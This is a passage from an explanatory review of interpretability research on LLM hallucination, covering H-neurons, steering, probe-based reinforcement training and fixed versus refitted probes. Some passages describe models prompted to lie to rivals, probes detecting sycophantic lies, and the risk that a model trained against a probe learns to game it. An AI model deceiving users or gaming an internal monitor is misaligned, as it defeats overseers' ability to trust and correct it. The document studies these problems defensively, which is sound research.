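Some researchers have tried to trace hallucination to individual neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour. The geometry study by Lee and colleagues (August 2026) found no fixed set of "hallucination neurons". The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

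Gao and colleagues asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept, for each model, 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For every feed-forward neuron, they divided the size of its contribution to the hidden state by the size of the layer's total feed-forward output. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these ratios whether an answer was wrong, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. On new trivia questions, classifiers using the H-neurons correctly labeled 70% to 84% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons.

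| | Gao and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they call a neuron | A unit of a feed-forward network | One number in the hidden state |
| How many there are | 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B | About 4,000 per layer |
| Answers used | The model's own | Supplied |
| Size of the predictive set | Under 0.1% | 200, or about 5% |
| AUROC or accuracy of that set | 70% to 84% accuracy on trivia | AUROC of 0.933, against 0.950 for all |
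| Stability | Not reported | 4 of the top 20 shared across five splits of the data |

Lee and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with those on H-neurons, because a small group of neurons could cause hallucinations and leave detectable traces in many other parts of the model. This is possible. But they also say that Gao and colleagues looked for neurons that cause hallucinations, while their own study looked for neurons that help a probe detect them. This misdescribes how Gao and colleagues chose the H-neurons, since they also used a probe and tested the effect of the chosen neurons afterwards.

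The penalty offers a simpler explanation. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A probe makes identical predictions whether it gives one neuron a weight of 1 and the other 0, or gives each a weight of 0.5. The sum of the absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron the probe keeps. If the penalty used squared weights instead, it would be 1 for a single neuron and 0.5 for the even split, so the probe would give weight to both. A very short list of neurons may therefore reflect the choice of penalty, and many other lists might work just as well.

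*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on two models with 4 billion parameters. The probes also needed very few neurons, between 2 and 9 in the main runs, and detected hallucinations well on trivia and biomedical questions. But 19 of 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. With a penalty on squared weights, the highest-ranked neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection. A few neurons are evidently enough to predict many hallucinations, but neurons outside the selection also carry the signal.

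### What happens when researchers change the H-neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave in to a user who wrongly challenged a correct answer, or obeyed a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose. For each increase of 1 in the factor, the average rise was about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

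None of these tests measures how often a model answers ordinary factual questions wrongly. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control". They chose the number of neurons partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with those neurons silenced, so its performance on such questions is not an independent check for side effects.

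Cavus and colleagues did measure accuracy on factual questions, with disappointing results.

| Accuracy | Unchanged | H-neurons silenced | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy in both models, although we might expect accuracy to rise or stay the same if the neurons caused hallucinations. Doubling the neurons lowered it too. Because the drop from silencing was statistically significant, Cavus and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But in Gemma, intervening on random neurons also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for these neurons. Both models may work a little worse after any such intervention, and Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities to rule this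 out.

Even so, the drop doesn't prove that silencing the neurons increased hallucination, because the grader counted abstentions as incorrect. If silencing made Gemma abstain more, its accuracy could have fallen even as it made fewer false statements. Separate counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers would show whether this happened.

### Side effects and repetitive summaries

Steering can reduce hallucination by damaging the model's writing. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect statements that a news article doesn't support, then steered Gemma-2-2B along the probe's direction as it summarised articles. They generated 128 summaries at each steering strength and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each summary contained a hallucination.

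| | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest steering towards hallucination | 86% | Under 5% |
| Strongest steering away from it | 35% | 84% |

A summary that repeats the same phrase makes few claims, so it has few chances to make a false one. The direction may also partly represent repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least like hallucinations were consistently repetitive. They describe the intervention as evidence that the direction controls hallucination, but it might equally control how much new material the model adds, true or false. Counting the supported claims in each summary would help distinguish these explanations.

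Perplexity on ordinary text, which Li and colleagues reported, is a useful general check, but it can miss damage to a particular skill. Researchers should also test reasoning, coding and instruction following with the intervention in place, and read some of the output to catch problems such as repeated sentences, which can occur even when the hallucination score improves.

Most of these experiments used small models, and the effects seem to weaken as models grow. Ferrando and colleagues found subtler effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, and Gao and colleagues found that their larger models responded less to the same scaling. Anthropic studied a commercial model, but its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of tens of words. Its Michael Batkin example shows that the mechanism exists, without showing how many of Claude's everyday hallucinations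 the mechanism causes.

### From "can change" to "normally causes"

An intervention can change a behaviour that has a different cause in ordinary use. Steering Gemma hard enough along the unknown-entity direction makes it abstain, but this alone doesn't show that the direction causes the model to abstain without steering. Removing the direction is a better test, because removing a component the model doesn't use usually leaves the behaviour unchanged.

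Conversely, removing a neuron that matters can have no visible effect if the model has a backup. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a total, and the model answers whenever the total is at least 1. Silencing either neuron leaves a total of 1, so the model still answers and both neurons look irrelevant. Silencing both makes it abstain. This is a practical concern because Cavus and colleagues found many close stand-ins for the H-neurons. They suggest drawing control neurons from the same correlated groups as the H-neurons. Researchers could also silence a whole group at once.

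To test whether misfires like Claude's are a common cause of hallucination, researchers would need a sample of false answers that a model gave without intervention. They would check how often the known-entity feature was active in those answers, then lower it to its normal level for an unknown name. Suppose it was active in 60 of 100 false answers, and lowering it turned 45 of those into abstentions. The feature would then be necessary for about 45% of the false answers in the sample, and the other 55% would need another explanation or a test for backup mechanisms. Researchers would need to keep the feature within its normal range, because a very large change could make the model abstain whatever the original cause.

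Even a clear result would not necessarily provide a way to reduce hallucination. The known-entity feature also allows Claude to answer questions about Michael Jordan, so turning it down everywhere would remove correct answers along with invented ones. A useful method would have to make the feature more accurate, so that it is active for people the model can describe but not for names it merely recognises.

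## Studies that measure outputs and internals together

To tell whether a training method has improved something inside a model, researchers must grade its answers and examine its hidden states, both before and after training. Few studies do all of this, but several from 2025 and 2026 do much of it. In most of them, the hidden states already contained useful information, and the change was in how well the model used it.

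### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and formula to score what a model knows internally and what it expresses. For each question, they ranked a set of correct and incorrect answers and measured how often correct answers ranked above incorrect ones. To score expressed knowledge, they ranked the answers by the model's output probability of either writing each answer or replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. To score internal knowledge, they ranked the answers with a linear probe.

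One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability that Gemma 2 9B gave each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model about each answer did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

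In the full test, Gekhman and colleagues gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if the model had never produced it. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

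The probe learned from labelled answers to other questions and the output measures did not, so some of the gap may come from the labels. More surprisingly, on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The correct answers in the probe's training set were ones that the model favoured, so a probe that had only learned to rank likely answers highly would have ranked these very unlikely ones last. The probe might instead rank the names of real people and companies above names the model made up. Adding a real but wrong name to each list of answers would show how often that happens.

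This knowledge is hard to turn into better answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer.

The expressed and internal scores in *Inside-Out* would be useful for testing a method for reducing hallucination, though the paper doesn't test one. If training raised the expressed score towards an unchanged internal score, the model would probably have learned to use what it already knew. If both scores rose, the model might have learned new facts.

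### Training a model with probes

In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used the information in a model's hidden states to train it. They first had Gemma-3-12B write long answers to about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly 5 million claims from these answers and checked them with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims, marked 23% as unsupported and gave no verdict on the rest.

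Gemma then reviewed each unsupported claim and kept, corrected or retracted it. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on Gemini's labels. One finds the claims in a text, and another predicts which claims are false. A third predicts whether a correction fixes the error, and the fourth predicts whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

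They then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At each step, Gemma wrote new answers, the probes flagged claims that were probably false, and Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. A probe scored each response, while the original Gemma checked that it was readable and specific. A correction could score up to 0.95 points and a retraction up to 0.65, because corrections are harder. Keeping the claim scored zero. Scoring the first 300 of the 360 steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini search the web each time would have cost an estimated $344,000.

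Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to score well on it without improving its answers. During training, the probes therefore read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained model, with the probes running while it writes, is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. When a probe flags a claim, the model writes 32 responses, the system inserts the best one after the claim, and the model continues writing. The table shows how much of the reduction comes from each source, calculated from the published counts for 999 test prompts and averaged over three runs.

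| | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the errors they resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction. This reduction is still interesting because the training rewarded Gemma for repairing claims, not for writing accurate answers in the first place.

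The largest part of the reduction comes from how inserted text affects what the model writes next. Once an answer contains "actually, let me check that", the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The model may avoid building on an earlier error, or it may make claims more cautiously. Much of the reduction requires no training. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections and retractions reduced the original model's hallucinations by 24.9%.

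The last 13% is a net figure. In an average answer, the probes flag 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 false claims, and the model corrects 1.2 of those and retracts 1.9. The probes also flag 0.9 claims that are not false. The trained model never keeps these claims, and the calculation counts each one as a new error, which leaves a net reduction of 2.2 errors. The original model kept between 29% and 44% of such claims. Training gave no reward for keeping a flagged claim, which seems to have taught the model never to do so.

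A retraction also counts as much as a correction in this total. In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then added that it was not aware of such a case and that the user should check the source. The Commission blocked the merger in 2019, so the answer still contains a false date and doesn't give the right one.

We can isolate the effect of training by comparing the trained and untrained models in the same system, with one response per flagged claim instead of 32. By the published counts, the untrained model makes 12.0 false claims per answer and the trained one 7.6, or 37% fewer. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which Gemma learned to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions. With the probes on, this version made 39% fewer false claims than the original model, compared with 31% fewer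 for the untrained model. Without the probes, it hallucinated as much as before fine-tuning. They ran that comparison only once.

### Checks for side effects

On its own, the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6), so its lower counts of false claims did not come from making fewer claims. With inserted corrections, the average fell to 59.1, but false claims fell by more than the total did, so the number of other claims rose from about 46 to about 50.

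Gemini also compared unlabeled answers from the trained and original models, and chose the trained model's in 508 of 999 cases. Scores changed by no more than a point on nine of ten standard benchmarks, but fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Prasad and colleagues describe performance as comparable, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a 2-point drop is probably not due to chance. It could reflect a small loss of knowledge or a change in how the model formats its answers.

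Inserted corrections caused another problem in about 3% of answers. In one, the model generated a false statement that it had never heard of the court case it was describing, then kept returning to the case and retracting what it had just written.

The probe that predicts false claims did much better in validation than in use. Its AUROC was 0.94 in validation, but in the final system the probes caught only 56% of false claims, and 85% of their flags were right. These measures aren't directly comparable, because the catch rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a claim, which was 0.7. The validation test was also easier, since Gemini had already located the claims. Training the model seems to have barely lowered the catch rate. The published counts imply that the probes caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, before any corrections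 were inserted.

### The same grader on both sides

The probes' accuracy and the fall in false claims both depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments, so they are not independent internal and external evidence. Gemini supplied the labels used to train the probes and scored the final answers, with the same instructions and search tool.

Suppose Gemini wrongly marks three true claims per answer as unsupported because it can't find them online. The probes would learn to flag such claims, and the training would reward the model for avoiding or retracting them. Gemini's count of false claims would then fall by up to three per answer, or 17%, even though the model made just as many false claims and left out some true ones. The probes would also have a high AUROC, because their test labels would contain the same mistake.

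The shared grader also affects another comparison. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim and choose one. Gemini judged that 34% of the chosen responses resolved the error when the probes helped choose, but only 22% did when Gemma rated its own responses in words. This gap resembles the one in *Inside-Out*, but the probes, unlike Gemma's ratings, had been trained on Gemini's grades.

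The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's decisions by hand, so a gross error is unlikely, but they don't report how often they agreed with them. A blind audit of both models' answers, by people or by another company's grader, would be a stronger test.

### Fixed and refitted probes

To compare a model's hidden states before and after training, researchers can use a fixed probe, which is trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the later version. They can also use refitted probes, which are trained separately on each version. Either approach can give a misleading result.

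Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and in the original model the first is high for wrong answers and low for correct ones. After training, the first number is the same for every answer, and the second separates wrong answers from correct ones. A fixed probe, fitted to the original model, uses the first number, so its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and it looks as if the information is gone. A probe refitted after training uses the second number and still scores 1.0.

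Refitting a probe can change its score even when the hidden states stay the same. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers that both separate correct from wrong answers in the examples used for fitting, but only the first does so on the test questions. A probe that relies on the first number scores 1.0 on the test, and one that relies on the second scores 0.5. A researcher who refits the probe for each version of the model might get the first probe before training and the second after it, and wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the information.

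*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its experiments, the prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe could have learned either one. With a rival the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the expected answer predicts the opposite of the true value. If its AUROC for the truth is 0.08, its AUROC for the expected answer must be 0.92. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

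In one study, a researcher gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts and tested it in conversations with rivals, without changing its weights. A single fixed probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across the prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and their low scores alone would have made it look as if some prompts had erased the truth from the hidden states. The gap was largest for one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both had been perfect on new conversations with allies.

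In another experiment, fixed probes failed when Jayabahu moved from a task that stated the secret value to one where Gemma-2-9B had to work it out by comparing two quantities. A fixed probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. He recommends reporting results for both kinds of probe, and training probes on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on a version of Gemma that lied to rivals every time, while one trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mix of allies and rivals may not explain the whole difference.

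These experiments involve deliberate lies about a value that is usually written in the prompt, rather than facts the model must recall, such as a birthplace, but the same ambiguity can arise with hallucinations. If a model is confident on every question it gets right and unsure on every question it gets wrong, a probe trained on those questions can't separate correctness from confidence. Training that makes the model less confident would then change the probe's scores, even if the hidden states contained no new information about correctness. Including confident errors, such as popular misconceptions, in the probe's training examples would help separate the two.

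Fixed and refitted probes perform similarly in some cases. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer trained further into an assistant. They used probes to classify simple statements as true or false, such as whether a city is in a given country. On six datasets, the base model's probe was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate on the assistant's hidden states than a probe fitted to the assistant. Steering the assistant along the base model's truth direction also worked about as well as steering it along its own. The further training evidently left this direction largely intact.

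The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. Removing the assistant's refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's version left them at 95%. Probes for truth may also carry over less well to other kinds of falsehood after chat training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood were worse at detecting sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, in the chat versions of two Llama models than in the base versions. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

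Prasad and colleagues also made a fixed-probe comparison. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections or retractions, based on the hidden states of either the frozen original model or the trained model. The chosen responses resolved about 55% of the detected errors in both cases. The training therefore didn't disrupt the information these probes read, but a refitted probe might have found new information that they missed.

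### Different behaviour from the same information

A model's behaviour can change a great deal even when a probe finds little change in what the model represents. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports an example using maths problems that lack a necessary fact, such as the initial rate needed to calculate the cost of a 36-minute phone call. Reasoning models often notice the gap while working on such a problem, then answer anyway. Ten training steps on a single such problem substantially improved the accuracy of two Qwen3 models across seven benchmarks. After training, fixed probes from the base model detected missing facts as well as before, but the models noticed a gap and answered anyway almost ten times less often. The training seems to have taught the models to act on gaps they could already detect.

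In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe results with answers from six open base models and the assistants their developers made from them. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect that distinction until after further training.

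The same training made the models worse at another task, telling German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Probes could separate the two, but the models mostly could not do so in their answers, and after training those answers got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. A probe's success therefore didn't predict whether training would improve the answers.

Laubrock also tested what determines the direction of such a change. He fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts labelled as human or AI. Other copies got the same conversations and texts, but with random labels or an unrelated question. The correct labels improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where AI writing has different features. The results of probes on the model's hidden states for the texts changed little. Because every copy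 had the same conversations, the extra training alone can't explain the difference.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering "Unknown" as an option made models abstain more and lowered their accuracy. According to the paper, the middle layers still carried the correct answer, but the later layers overrode it. A method that worked this way would remove some hallucinations but also suppress correct answers.

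### Four possible results

A before-and-after study can find that the outputs improved, that the hidden states changed, both, or neither. Each of these results can be interpreted in more than one way.

| Outputs | Hidden states | Likely readings |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Changed | The model has better information about its errors, or can use it more easily. The internal change may also be a by-product that doesn't affect the answers. |
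| Improved | No change found | The model makes better use of information it already had, or it just abstains more. The grader may have misjudged the new answers, or the probe may have missed a change. |
| Not improved | Changed | New information is present but doesn't affect the answers, or the probe has detected a change in style. The test may also be too small to show a real gain. |
| Not improved | No change found | The method probably did nothing on these questions, unless both measurements are too crude to detect its effect. |

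The results of *AbstentionOPSD* and *Features as Rewards* belong in the second row. For *AbstentionOPSD*, "makes better use of information" seems the best reading, because the models' reasoning already identified the missing fact. The case is weaker for *Features as Rewards*, because with its shared grader, misjudged answers could also explain the results.

Whether a probe finds a change can also depend on which hidden states it is applied to. Laubrock's probes for negated statements were almost perfect before training, so they could hardly improve. But the hidden states must have changed somewhere, since the same prompt led to a different answer after training.

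In the first row, the two kinds of evidence agree, but neither that agreement nor another probe can establish that the internal change produced the gain. Training changes many things at once. A model might develop a clearer signal for unfamiliar names and also learn to write "I'm not sure" more often, with no connection between the two.

### Undoing the internal change

To test whether an internal change caused a gain in benchmark score, researchers can undo the change in the trained model and check whether the gain disappears. They run the trained model on the test questions, but replace its hidden states at chosen layers and tokens with those of the original model. Then they grade the new answers.

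Suppose the original model gives 300 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and the trained model gives 200. If restoring one set of hidden states raises the number to 280, it has undone 80% of the improvement. As a control, the researchers make an equally large but unrelated change. If that raises the total to 210, general disruption probably accounts for about 10 of the 80 added errors. As with any intervention, the researchers also need to count abstentions and read some of the answers.

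The replacement has to be small to be informative, because restoring every hidden state at the top layer would bring back the original model's predictions whatever training had changed. The two models must also read the same text, which they no longer do once their answers differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by restoring only the states at the question's tokens and letting the trained model write its answer from there. If they suspect a particular direction or group of neurons, they can alter that instead. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several candidates, including a very small group of neurons that can shift a model from answering an ambiguous question to asking for clarification.

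Laubrock ran a version of this test by swapping hidden states between models before and after training. He traced the improvement on negated statements in four models. From the middle layers onward, it depended on the states at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the instruction to reply and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. As a control, he combined layers from the two versions and tested them on facts that both had judged equally well. His results link an internal change to better answers, but those answers were one-word verdicts on statements someone else had written, so the test still has to be run on facts that a model recalls by itself.

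The reverse test puts the trained model's states into the original model and checks whether the gain appears. A failure here is harder to interpret, because the original model may lack the later steps needed to use the new states. When Du and colleagues moved hidden states between versions of a model, the base model's states almost always worked in the trained model, but the trained model's states often failed in the base model. A failed undo test can also mislead if a backup mechanism in the trained model preserves the gain.

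Switching off the probes undoes most of the gain in *Features as Rewards*, leaving a 10% reduction in hallucination in the trained model's own writing. To explain the remaining reduction, researchers would have to swap internal states between the original and trained versions of Gemma. Prasad and colleagues did not do this, and describe the mechanisms behind the changes as still elusive.

### Closed models

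The undo test requires a model's hidden states from before and after training. Outside researchers can run it on closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only if the developer gives them access to these states. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, described earlier, show that a developer can intervene on a commercial model, but they examined only one version of the model. The figures for factual errors quoted earlier from OpenAI's system cards all come from grading outputs.

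Outside researchers who can't access a closed model's internals can apply a published method to an open model and run the undo test there. This would test the method, but a closed model trained the same way might have reached a similar score through different internal changes.
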